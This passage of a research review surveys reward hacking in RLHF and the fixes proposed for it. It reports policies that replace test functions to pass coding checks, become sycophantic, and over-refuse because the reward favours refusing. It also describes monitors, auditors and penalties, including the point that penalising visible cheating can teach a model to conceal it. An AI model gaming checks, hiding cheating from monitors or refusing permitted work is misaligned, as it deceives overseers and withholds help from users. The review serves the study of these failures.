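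Later work mostly supports the curves. *Scaling Laws* did not find a clean rule for the effect of more data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain was roughly proportional to the square root of the divergence or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. If this rule holds, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the maximum gain by only about 35%. Their proof assumes that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it, which is too pessimistic for a real reward model, but the formula still explained 97 to 99% of the variation in their experiments.

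*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve also fitted these methods' results well, with GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. The best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than that it rises and then falls.

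Experiments with a gold model cannot detect every failure. If the model is as biased toward long answers as human judges are, the simulation counts longer answers as better. Gao and colleagues consider this gap between the labels and what people actually want to be the main limitation of their work.

### Length penalties and separate length scores

Policies are known to exploit reward models by writing long answers, and the simplest fix is a penalty for each token (a word or part of one). In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) tested this fix on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens and trained each version four times. The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence. Its accuracy fell on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, but did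 not change on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the changes.

Lamparth and colleagues think that the penalty redirected optimisation from length to confidence. A simpler explanation is that hedges take up words, so a length penalty discourages them even if the reward model doesn't reward confidence. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one from the length experiment. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged, and adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by 22.6% on average. The reward model in the length experiment therefore probably favoured confidence, so both effects could have contributed.

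A length correction did not prevent overoptimisation in direct alignment. It changed the trade-off between divergence and quality, but quality still declined with further training, and the correction may have made the decline worse.

ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length, and discards the length output when training the policy. Beigi, Jin and colleagues later compared it with other fixes in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. On one Llama model, ordinary reinforcement learning increased the average summary from 142 tokens to 341, while ODIN increased it to 192, preventing about three quarters of the unwanted growth. ODIN's summaries also overlapped slightly more with the reference summaries than those from ordinary training did, and GPT-4o preferred them to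 the starting model's 62.4% of the time, compared with 56.2% for summaries from ordinary training.

Developers can also remove length bias from the training data, but they can easily overcorrect. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on school mathematics problems with a concise correct answer of about 171 words, a verbose correct answer of about 477 words, and a wrong answer of about 184 words. An older reward model favoured verbosity. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the data to prevent this, penalised verbosity and sometimes scored the wrong answer above the verbose correct one.

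Fein and colleagues corrected both errors inside the reward models. They averaged the internal activations for verbose answers, subtracted the average for concise ones, and removed the resulting direction from every activation. This closed the accuracy gaps without making the models worse at judging concise answers. The same method reduced biases against hedging and towards answers in a particular position without significantly lowering accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models. The method did not work well for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. These biases do not seem to correspond to a single direction that can be removed.

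### Bold text and lists

Once long answers no longer earn extra reward, a policy might turn to bold text or lists. Formatting would be easy to exploit, although the clearest measured shift after a length fix is towards confidence. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a small number of misleading pairs to clean training data, so that the label favoured a bold version of an otherwise identical answer in 0.7% of pairs and a list version in 1.4%. The reward model trained on this data preferred bold answers 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. Filtering the data reduced the bias somewhat but substantially lowered performance on RewardBench, a general test.

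In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) kept the data but weighted each pair based on its measured effect on the model's errors. For a 9-billion-parameter reward model, this raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on pairs whose style points towards the wrong answer, without lowering overall accuracy. If overall accuracy stayed level, accuracy on the other pairs must have dropped, presumably because the old model had judged some of them correctly by their style.

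The reweighting also made the reward model worse on some of the test's safety questions. Wang and colleagues traced this to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by running the method without them. A developer who finds such a cause can correct it directly instead of guessing at a new penalty. The same weights also worked for smaller and larger models in the same family, and partly for a model from another family.

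Correcting a reward model for several features at once might leave a policy fewer ways to exploit it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for five style features together, including length, the number of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text. Such a method still requires someone to list the features first.

### Ensembles

An ensemble doesn't require such a list, because it uses disagreement between reward models to reveal errors. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, each with different random starting values for the output layer and a different order of examples. A larger gold model supplied the labels, and in some runs the researchers reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

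With best-of-n sampling, ensembles improved final quality over the average single reward model by about 30% when the labels were clean and by up to about 75% when they were noisy. Taking the ensemble's lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from its mean score, prevented overoptimisation up to n = 12,500, the largest value tested. Taking the mean alone did not prevent it when labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, even the first two rules only reduced overoptimisation, but adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 stopped it with no notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which did reduce quality.

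The fix clearly worked, but in a setting that suits ensembles, because the reversed labels were random. Human judges make some of the same mistakes repeatedly, and all five reward models would learn those. Eisenstein and colleagues studied ensembles in the same year and found that they reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the members often shared systematic errors, according to *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025).

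### Retraining on generated failures

Developers can also search for a reward model's mistakes before a policy exploits them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, did this with a method called REFORM. They generated answers with a policy trained to give good ones, choosing each next word from the policy's most likely options and favouring those that the reward model scored low. This produced good answers with undeservedly low scores. A second policy, trained on reversed preferences, produced bad answers with undeservedly high scores. Pathmanathan and Huang generated these variants for 5% of the training pairs, kept those that the reward model ranked wrongly, added them to the training data with the correct ranking, and retrained the reward model.

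The retrained models were more robust on average when the researchers disguised harmful answers with padding, capital letters, repetition or misspelling. Accuracy on ordinary pairs held up, as did the readability, diversity and usefulness of answers from policies trained or selected with the new reward model. This is fairly good evidence that the fix did not cause a general decline. The labels are a weak point because they are based on which policy wrote each answer. If the "good" policy writes a bad answer, retraining teaches the reward model to score it highly. Pathmanathan and Huang used two other language models to check that the answers generally matched their labels, and suggest collecting human judgements in practice.

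Bukharin and colleagues' Adv-RM (2025) searches for answers on which reward models disagree and then retrains on them. Like ensembles, it misses answers that every model overrates, because these produce no disagreement. Beigi and colleagues say this is why their own method did better on sycophancy and cheating in code.

Their method trains a "hacker" model to exploit a fixed reward model and an "auditor" to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. When they train the real policy, they multiply each reward by a factor between 0 and 1 that falls as the auditor rates an exploit more likely. This lowers only positive rewards, so its effect depends on where the reward model's zero lies, which is arbitrary. They also tried retraining the reward model on the hacker's answers. The table gives their results for one Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

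| Method | Sycophancy (%) | Helpfulness score | Summary length (tokens) | Cheating in code (%) | Code passing held-out tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.1 | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8 | 31.6 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9 | 37.1 |
| With KL penalty | 53.8 | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7 | 34.8 |
| ODIN | 48.4 | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2 | 36.4 |
| Ensemble (mean) | 49.8 | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6 | 36.5 |
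| Adv-RM | 47.6 | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| Retraining on hacker's answers | 43.1 | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| Auditor | 36.4 | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4 | 38.4 |

Every fix reduced the failure it targeted. In the sycophancy runs, every fix except the auditor also lowered helpfulness by at least 6 points compared with ordinary training. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, answers produced with those fixes still won slightly more often than answers from ordinary training, so the benefit may have outweighed the loss of helpfulness. The auditor's inventors ran the comparison between fixes, so the auditor's lead needs independent confirmation.

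The table reports one targeted failure for each task, so it cannot show whether a length fix made the policy more sycophantic. Failures can spread between tasks. A model trained only to cheat in code became 22.5% more sycophantic, although its training did not reward sycophancy.

### Rewards that favour refusing

Safety training creates another easy way for a policy to earn reward, which is to refuse. A refusal is short and easy to recognise, and a reward that penalises harmful answers more than needless refusals will encourage the policy to refuse when unsure. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in models that answer questions about images.

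Apart from a length penalty, the researchers' first reward depended only on whether the question was risky and whether the model refused. On a risky question, refusing scored 3 points and answering scored −3. On a harmless one, refusing scored −1.5 and answering scored 1.5. A model that cannot distinguish the two therefore scores higher on average by refusing whenever the chance of risk exceeds one third. About 36% of the questions in the main training set were risky, so refusing everything would score an average of 0.12 points and answering everything would score −0.12. The length penalty of 0.01 points per word widened this gap, because refusals are short. The researchers built in this bias deliberately, and also made refusing score higher than answering on ambiguous questions.

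A separate, much larger model judged the responses for reward hacking, such as refusing unnecessarily, repeating a stock refusal or ignoring the question. For the smallest model, 42.6% of responses to clear-cut questions showed reward hacking, rising to 48.1% when the test included ambiguous questions. The rate was lower for larger models, but even with 32 billion parameters, 54.9% of a model's responses were worse than its responses before reinforcement learning.

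The second reward was a fix for over-refusal. It made answering ambiguous questions pay better than refusing, reduced the weight on the decision to refuse, and gave up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer. A third reward added points for naming things in the image and subtracted points for words found in neither the reference nor a list of the image's contents. These are the hacking rates on clear-cut questions:

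| Parameters | Refusal only | With reference answer | With image keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The second reward reduced hacking at every size. Average quality rose during training, whereas it had fallen with the first reward. Between 26% and 42% of responses were still worse than before training. The judge's criteria for hacking do not cover answering a dangerous question, so a policy could lower its hacking rate by refusing too little. The quality score does penalise dangerous answers, so its improvement is better evidence for this fix than the drop in hacking. Because several parts of the reward changed together, it is unclear which one helped most.

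Yao and colleagues conclude that the third reward created a new exploit, since a policy could earn reward by mentioning objects without using them to answer. This is plausible, but the increases of 2 to 3 points are about the size of the random error on a test of 320 questions. The result is more convincing because the increase appeared at all four model sizes, and because the smallest model showed a larger increase of 6 points when the test included ambiguous questions.

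They also report that replacing the keyword check with a language model's judgement solved the problem, since adding image evidence then reduced hacking from 10.0% to 8.5%. That experiment used questions about charts, so the task changed along with the check. The same model supplied the reward and judged the results, so this small improvement is not independent evidence.

### Monitors and other training interventions

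Aria Wong's *Steering RL Training* (2025) compared interventions on a task where cheating is easy to verify. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters had to solve programming problems, but a loophole let it replace the function that tested its code. Before training, it cheated or tried to cheat in 0.09% of answers. After 200 training steps with no intervention, it cheated in about 79%, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the test function.

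Wong added monitors that flagged cheating during training. One intervention subtracted a penalty from the reward for flagged answers, and another, called screening, left those answers out of the update. She ran each combination three times and compared it with a model trained without the loophole, measuring how often the models cheated and how well they solved problems.

| Monitor | Penalty | Screening |
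|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of cheating | About 0% cheating | 0.9% cheating |
| Probe of the model's internal activations | 0% cheating | Cheating spread in one run |
| Another language model as judge | Protected against cheating, but the model learned less | Cheating spread in two of three runs, and the model learned less |

With perfect monitoring, both interventions produced models that programmed better than the model trained without the loophole. Wong had not expected this and offers only tentative explanations. The model still cheated a little under perfect screening. Screening removed every successful cheat from the updates, but the model kept learning from correct answers that also replaced the test, and it replaced the test more often over time. The penalty did not have this problem.

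More accurate monitors generally left the model better at programming, but Wong found no significant relationship between a monitor's accuracy and the rate of cheating. The probe was right about 80% of the time during training and prevented cheating in every penalty run. With a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time, the cheating rate averaged 15% because cheating took hold in one of the three runs. Wong suggests that the probe may detect an early stage of cheating. The type of error could also matter, since false alarms and missed cheating lower accuracy equally but affect training differently. The language-model judge was right only about half the time, yet it caught most of the cheating, and its many false alarms may explain why the model learned less.

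Wong also tried inoculation prompting, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable, so that it is less likely to cheat when it hasn't been told this. Results varied widely between runs, and most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a great deal, so three runs per method are too few to estimate how often any method fails. On Manifund's funding page, *mitigating reward hacking through rl training interventions*, someone else who used Wong's code reports that it replicates.

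*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* adds a medical conversation task in which part of the reward is for sycophancy, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* adds a third task, writing biographies. Penalising visible signs of cheating can also train a model to hide them.

Some fixes need no monitor. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applies a KL penalty to the model's predictions for the words of the prompt, but not to its answers. Across three tasks, this kept the cheating rate below 3%, compared with up to 100% under ordinary training, and accuracy on the real task was at least as high. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* transforms the reward model's score before training on it. Policies trained this way beat those from competing methods by at least 5 percentage points on a test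 of general answers, and resisted reward hacking over two full passes through the training data.

### How often researchers look for side effects

A study that measures only the failure it set out to fix cannot show whether the fix moved the problem elsewhere. Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved or reversed. Their demanding standard requires researchers to optimise a policy against the corrected reward and then measure several features of its answers. Some of the 30 works may therefore have checked for side effects and still fallen short.

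Of the experiments on length, formatting, ensembles, retraining, refusals and Wong's monitors, the nine with enough detail to check all measured general quality or accuracy as well as the targeted failure, which can show whether a fix made the model worse overall. At least four also tracked another specific failure: Lamparth and colleagues measured confidence, Wang and colleagues checked safety questions, Beigi and colleagues looked for effects across tasks, and Wong counted attempted cheating separately from successful cheating.

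Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing each fix with at least two starting policies and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness. These checks would catch some common failures, but they would have missed the fiction-writing policy that put "galactic" into nearly every story.

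## Experiments that follow several fixes in a row

A fix can pass every check after one round of training and fail in the next. Few researchers have followed a learned reward through several fixes, but people who evolve computer programs have been patching their fitness measures since at least the 1990s. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 of their anecdotes, one of which records a complete sequence of fixes.

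The researcher Ofria wanted to study how digital organisms (self-copying programs that mutate) cope with a high mutation rate. Organisms that performed certain tasks could copy themselves faster, and he wanted to keep this advantage out of the experiment. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates held steady for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them, so they looked dead during the test.

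Ofria's first patch made the test inputs as varied as the normal ones. This helped, but copying rates kept rising, because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had an even chance of getting through the test, and if it did, it copied itself faster afterwards. For his next successful fix, Ofria replaced the separate test with tracking of copying rates along each line of descent, and deleted, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

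Other patches in the collection worked less well. Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored each one by the highest point its centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. Krcah then scored them on how far their lowest block rose from the ground. Some scores improved nearly tenfold because the creatures had become long poles with heavy heads that toppled over and swung their feet into the air. In another project, a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put every atom at the same point. The physicists patched their energy model, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

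GenProg, a program that evolves repairs for faulty software, is the collection's best example of patching that worked. It once deleted the files containing the correct answers, and it got around a limit on processor time by producing programs that slept forever. According to the collection, changing the score or banning the behaviour eventually led to working repairs in all these cases. It probably helped that a programmer can usually tell whether a repaired program works. The collection is made up of anecdotes that surprised the researchers involved, so it can't show how often a first patch fails.

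### Penalties added during training

Baldo and colleagues patched their counselling reward repeatedly during training by subtracting a growing list of penalties from it. Every five steps, a large model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, two for each of 16 prompts. It is also given each answer's reward and whether that was above or below the average for the prompt. It looks for flaws in the high-scoring answers, since training already discourages the low-scoring ones.

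A proposed penalty must describe a flaw that a judge could recognise in a single answer, and GLM 5.2 must have found that flaw under at least two prompts. A second check rejects the proposal if an active penalty already covers the same behaviour. At most one penalty is added to the list at a time, and a penalty is removed when none of the sampled answers at a step triggers it. A smaller model checks every answer the policy writes against the whole list, and the answer loses half a point for each listed behaviour it shows.

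The list is in effect a rubric of only things to avoid, and GLM 5.2 revises it as the policy changes. Training continues during these revisions, and an updated list takes effect with the next batch of answers.

They tested the method on a 35-billion-parameter model in two tasks, counselling and fiction, and evaluated each with a benchmark that supplied no reward. For counselling, the policy wrote replies in conversations drawn from a private set of 10,000. MindEval then scored it from 1 to 6 on whole conversations with simulated patients. For fiction, the policy wrote stories for 12,414 prompts, using a public reward model trained on readers' preferences. EQ-Bench, a creative-writing benchmark, scored other stories from 0 to 100.

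| Training signal | Best checkpoint | Average, steps 150–200 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 3.80 |
| Fiction, reward model alone | 58.9 | 56.0 | 54.8 |
| Fiction, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 | 60.5 |

In both tasks, the penalised policy at the end of training beat the best checkpoint of the unpenalised one, so stopping the unpenalised run early, even with perfect timing, would not have matched it. With penalties, quality still fell from its best checkpoint by 0.12 points in counselling and 1.6 in fiction, compared with 0.32 and 4.1 without them. Some of each drop is probably noise, because the highest of several measurements tends to be an overestimate.

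GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties, simulated the patients and scored the MindEval conversations, so the result could have reflected its biases. Baldo and colleagues had two other language models score the same conversations. The late advantage was 0.45 points with GLM 5.2 as judge, and 0.46 and 0.64 with the other two.

About half of the 0.45-point difference came from the MindEval criterion closest to what the penalties punish, which measures whether replies sound natural and avoid repeated phrases and templates. Late in training, the penalised policy scored 3.66 on it and the unpenalised one 2.52. The penalised policy also scored 0.19 to 0.35 points higher on each of the other four criteria, which include clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, so the penalties seem to have improved more than style.

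### Whether the policy ran out of exploits

GLM 5.2 identified 20 behaviours to penalise in counselling. The first, added at step 5, was telling patients what they had realised before they had said so. Later ones included asking several questions in one reply, restating the patient's words at length, offering a list of options, and putting asides between dashes. Late in ordinary training, over 90% of replies to new prompts contained at least one of the 20 behaviours, and the average reply contained more than four. With the penalties, the average was below two.

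The penalties affected only the behaviors they described. Under both signals, the share of replies opening with "Okay" grew at first. With the evolving list, it kept growing until a penalty explicitly covered such openings. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only respond to exploits that have already appeared in the policy's answers.

If the reward model had a short list of weaknesses, GLM 5.2 should have found fewer new ones as training went on. Counting the penalties by the step at which they first joined the list gives a mixed picture:

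| Steps | New penalties, counselling | New penalties, fiction |
|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 6 | 6 |
| 51–100 | 5 | 5 |
| 101–150 | 3 | 2 |
| 151–200 | 6 | 2 |

Discovery of new problem behaviours slowed in fiction but not in counselling. The late counselling penalties, though, mostly dealt with small problems. Five of the last six were for behaviours that were fairly rare when GLM 5.2 detected them and that disappeared within a few steps. The most common behaviours from earlier in training persisted at low rates, and their penalties stayed on the list.

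Some late penalties also closely resemble earlier ones. Five of the 20, added at steps 25, 57, 102, 162 and 177, penalize unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or an exercise works. The check for duplicates should have rejected the later ones if an active penalty already covered them. Perhaps the earlier penalties had lapsed, or the policy had drifted to a form of explanation that their wording didn't cover, as in Yudkowsky's story of the blocked drugs. The check may also have been too lenient. In any case, the related behaviours that appeared late were rarer than the original ones, as expected if the sequence were converging.

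The fiction run contains a clearer case of a failure coming back. A penalty for excessive length was added to the list at step 25, later removed, and had to be restored at step 45. A rule that removes a penalty as soon as the behaviour disappears makes such a return more likely, because the penalty may be the reason the behaviour disappeared. Keeping penalties for longer would add little work, since the judge checks the whole list in one pass.

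It is unclear how much the constant revision contributed, because Baldo and colleagues didn't train a policy with all 20 penalties in place from the start. If such a policy had done equally well, the benefit would have come from a good list of penalties, which developers could reuse. If it had found other exploits, that would be evidence that developers have to revise the list as the policy changes.

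One experiment changed the training task instead of the signal. The policy wrote up to four replies in a conversation with a simulated patient, and the reward was their average score. The reward model could now see the policy's earlier replies, so it might have marked down repetition. But MindEval scores again rose and then fell without penalties, while the reward kept rising. With penalties, MindEval scores stayed high. GLM 5.2 listed 13 behaviours in this run, some of which, such as stacked questions, matched those from the single-reply run.

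### Retraining on the catalogued exploits

Baldo and colleagues also tried to repair the reward model itself, using their list of exploits and thousands of answers containing them. They retrained it on about 15,000 corrective pairs, but a new policy still overoptimised. They conclude that a policy is likely to find other ways to exploit a reward model even after developers correct specific biases.

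That conclusion is true, but it leaves out the size of the second failure. With the original reward model, the policy lost 0.32 MindEval points between its best and final checkpoints. The paper shows the second decline only as a curve, without figures. Retraining on the 15,000 pairs would have been worthwhile if it had reduced the decline to 0.1, even if every exploit had been new, but it would have achieved little if the decline had stayed at 0.3. A fair comparison would also need repeated runs, because a difference between two single runs could be ordinary variation.

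The exploits found after retraining differed less from the original ones than the paper suggests. GLM 5.2 listed 15 in the new run, which Baldo and colleagues call mostly different from the original 20, but at least six closely resemble old ones. Of these six, one is explaining clinical reasons at length, two are restating the patient's words, two are asking several questions at once, and one is offering a menu of options. One has the same title as before, "Stacked multi-part questions". The corrective pairs had targeted these behaviours directly, so retraining seems to have weakened some of the old biases without removing them.

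Comparing lists is also a rough way to detect displacement. GLM 5.2 is given 32 answers at a time and selects what to report, so two runs with the same reward model would probably produce somewhat different lists. The multi-reply run used the original reward model, and its list only partly matched the first. Some of the difference after retraining may therefore have other causes.

One new behaviour does look like a consequence of the fix. The policy sometimes ended a conversation with just "Night." or "Talk soon.", which GLM 5.2 described as dismissive. More than half of the original 20 penalties list added length as a fault of the behaviour, so the rejected answers in the corrective pairs were probably longer than the preferred ones. A reward model trained on those pairs could easily learn that shorter is better. This would be an overcorrection like the one in the invented length-penalty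 example, where the strongest penalty made the broken-off answer score highest.

### Fresh judgements in every round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied iterated RLHF, a more thorough kind of repair in which developers collect new judgements of the current policy's answers, train a new reward model, train the policy again, and repeat. Developers have used this method widely since 2022, when Bai and colleagues adopted it because their reward models had been trained on too few high-quality answers to rank them well.

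The experiment ran for four rounds. In each, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. The researchers trained a proxy reward model with 70 million parameters on the choices, then trained a policy with 410 million parameters against it for 6,000 steps. During training, they used the gold model to score answers to 2,000 other instructions. They ran nearly every variant with eight random seeds.

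They also varied what each round inherited from the ones before it.

| What developers can carry over | Options tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements | The latest 1,000, a mixture of the same total size, or all of them | Keeping all of them worked best |
| Reward models | The latest, a combination of all scores, or an average of all weights | Little difference with small reward models |
| Policy | Start again from the base policy, continue from the latest, or start partway between | Starting again was the most reliable |

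In the first round, the policy's gold score collapsed once the KL divergence from the base policy passed about 200, and it eventually fell below zero. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the base policy kept a positive gold score even at high divergence. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains shrank, and most variants improved little after the third round. Every variant still showed some overoptimisation after the fourth round, and proxy scores still drifted away from gold scores at high divergence.

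The curves of Gao, Schulman and Hilton would predict diminishing returns. Under the earlier assumptions for a training run split into equal parts, the first new reward model adds 0.69βd to the gold score, the second 0.41βd and the third 0.29βd. The match is loose because these figures describe one continuous run, while Wolf and colleagues did best by starting again each time.

More data explains part of the improvement. When developers keep all the comparisons, the fourth reward model trains on 4,000 and the first on only 1,000, and larger training sets reduce overoptimisation even without iteration. But reward models trained on only the latest 1,000 comparisons also did better than the first-round model. That variant had four seeds instead of eight, but the difference was large. Comparisons of the current policy's answers seem to improve the reward model more than the same number of comparisons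 of the base policy's answers, at least on the kinds of answers the trained policy gives.

Some of the options that use fewer resources became more competitive with a larger reward model. At 160 million parameters, taking the mean or minimum of all the reward models' scores came close to the results of keeping all the judgements. At 70 million parameters, taking the mean was no better than using only the latest reward model.

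### Starting again from the base policy

Whether the policy was restarted each round affected the outcome at least as much as how the reward model was repaired. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, training overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered, with the average gold score at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The same data strategy produced improvement in every round when the policy was restarted. Long training had also made the policy's answers less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning fewer alternatives to reward.

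Starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies worked better. Average scores rose steadily, and a larger reward model helped further, but the runs that had overoptimised badly did not recover. A good fix to the reward may therefore appear to fail because the policy was already damaged when the fix was applied. Testing the fix on a fresh copy of the base policy is a better way to judge the fix itself.

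Restarting discards useful training along with the exploits, which limits how much a policy can improve in total. Wolf and colleagues therefore think the partway approach might eventually overtake restarting with more rounds or better reward models, but they didn't run enough rounds to find out.

Restarting also brings the procedure closer to the setting of Perdomo and colleagues' theorem about repeated retraining, which assumes that new data depend only on the current model. If the policy always starts from the same place, its answers depend on the latest reward model and on chance. If it continues from the last round, they also depend on every earlier reward model. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that even with restarts, the policy may be too sensitive to the reward model for the theorem's guarantee to apply. They observed the levelling-off in experiments, and theory doesn't rule out larger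 swings in another setting.

### Why the two experiments came out differently

Baldo and colleagues retrained once and found that the policy still overoptimised. Wolf and colleagues would have reported something similar if they had stopped after their second round, but four rounds reduced the problem substantially without eliminating it. The two results are therefore compatible, and the number of rounds alone could explain much of the difference.

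The labels also differed. In the iterated experiment, the gold model labelled the current policy's outputs, so the labels penalised any flaw it could detect, including flaws nobody had described. In the counselling experiment, the corrective pairs contained no new judgements by psychologists. A reply counted as preferred if it avoided the 20 listed behaviours and the old reward model scored it in the top quarter.

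Using the old model's scores to select training replies could pass its remaining errors on to the new model. Suppose the old model gives an honest reply 2 points, a reply with a listed exploit 4, and a reply with an unlisted exploit 3, although a psychologist shown all three would rank the honest one first. A filter for high-scoring replies without listed exploits will choose the one with the unlisted exploit. Retraining then teaches the new model to prefer one exploit to another and gives it no information about the honest reply.

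Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues successfully repaired hand-written rewards using fresh preferences in every round, which fits this explanation. But some of the unstable alternatives they tested also received fresh preferences, so fresh preferences alone are not enough. The rule for changing the reward also has to avoid changing the policy completely each time.

The two experiments also used different standards of success. In the simulation, the proxy learns from the same gold model that later grades the policy, so enough data should eventually make them agree. The counselling reward model has no such link to MindEval. Even if it matched the psychologists' preferences for single replies perfectly, it might favour replies that lower the MindEval score for a whole conversation, and more corrective pairs would not fix this. The simulation therefore tends to overstate how well repeated fixing works.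 A decline on MindEval could also partly reflect a disagreement between two measures of quality, rather than an error that better training data could repair.

The counselling experiment therefore tested a weaker kind of repair against a harder standard. To find out which difference matters, researchers could have psychologists compare the current policy's replies in each round, retrain on their choices, and have other psychologists rate the results. This would cost far more than either experiment, although 1,000 comparisons per round is few compared with the samples already collected for the original reward model.

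### Updating a detector against new exploits

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* describes another way to make many corrections, through a contest between a hacker model and an auditor. The hacker earns less reward for answers the auditor flags, so it has to keep finding exploits the auditor misses. The auditor updates on a fixed schedule at first, and later only when the hacker is getting past it.

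Two precautions keep the auditor and the hacker from countering each other endlessly. The auditor keeps training on old exploits that are still hard for it to detect, so that training on new ones doesn't make it forget them. The hacker trains against a slowly changing average of past auditors, which prevents the pair from oscillating. Wolf and colleagues' results support the first precaution, since keeping old judgements helped there too. The second resembles the damping that steadied the ARPANET's routes.

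Beigi and colleagues say the finished auditor outperforms retraining the reward model because it supervises the policy constantly, whereas the policy can eventually get around a one-time repair. But the auditor no longer changes while they train the final policy, so it is also a one-time repair, although one that has been through many rounds of attack. The auditor also has access to the reward model's internal activations and can lower the reward directly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of repeated updating.

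The auditor could detect some exploits that it had not trained on. An auditor trained on sycophancy was fairly good at detecting answers that exploited length, and one trained on length was fairly good at detecting sycophancy. Auditors did only slightly better than chance when they were trained on either of these exploits and tested on cheating in code, or the reverse. A long series of successful fixes in one task may therefore offer little protection in a different one.

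### Short runs, small models and model judges

All these experiments followed a policy for a limited time, and some weaknesses take longer to appear. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the delay by deliberately adding known biases to the reward. One copy of a language model scored answers against a rubric. A second copy added a bonus of 0.5 if an answer contained a particular feature, such as a specific word or self-praise. Because the researchers recorded the rubric score and the bonus separately, they could tell roughly when the policy began to exploit the bonus.

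On a set of instruction-following tasks, a policy began exploiting preferences for particular words at step 116, a certain format at step 301, and self-praise at step 478. It never exploited a preference for blessing phrases during the run. The policy tended to exploit a preference sooner when the favoured feature was already correlated with good answers early in training. The odds of finding self-praise in a successful answer were about half those of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so ordinary learning discouraged it at first.

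The counselling and fiction runs lasted 200 steps. Steps aren't equivalent across different models and training settings, but runs of that length could easily have missed a weakness like the one for self-praise. This casts more doubt on the successes than on the failures, because a fix that seems to have worked after 200 steps may only have removed the exploits that the policy finds quickly.

The size of the policy could bias the results in the same direction. Wolf and colleagues defend using a small policy by noting that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same shape of overoptimisation curve at different policy sizes. That finding covers average scores, but a more capable policy can produce exploits that a smaller one can't. In the planted-bias experiment, the policy had 4 billion parameters and exploited the format bias unusually slowly. When the researchers asked the original model to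 write in that format, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features. A stronger model would presumably have exploited the format bias faster.

Finally, nearly every measure of quality here comes from another model, which may favor the same features that the policy has learned to exploit. The policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on a test of instruction following, while a policy trained without any bonus scored 33.3. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored higher, at 10.5 against 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge happened to favor that policy's habits. The three judges in the counselling experiment agreed with one another, so a quirk of any single model is unlikely to explain the gains, but all three could still favor responses that psychologists would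 not.

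## Whether the scores used to choose fixes predict real performance

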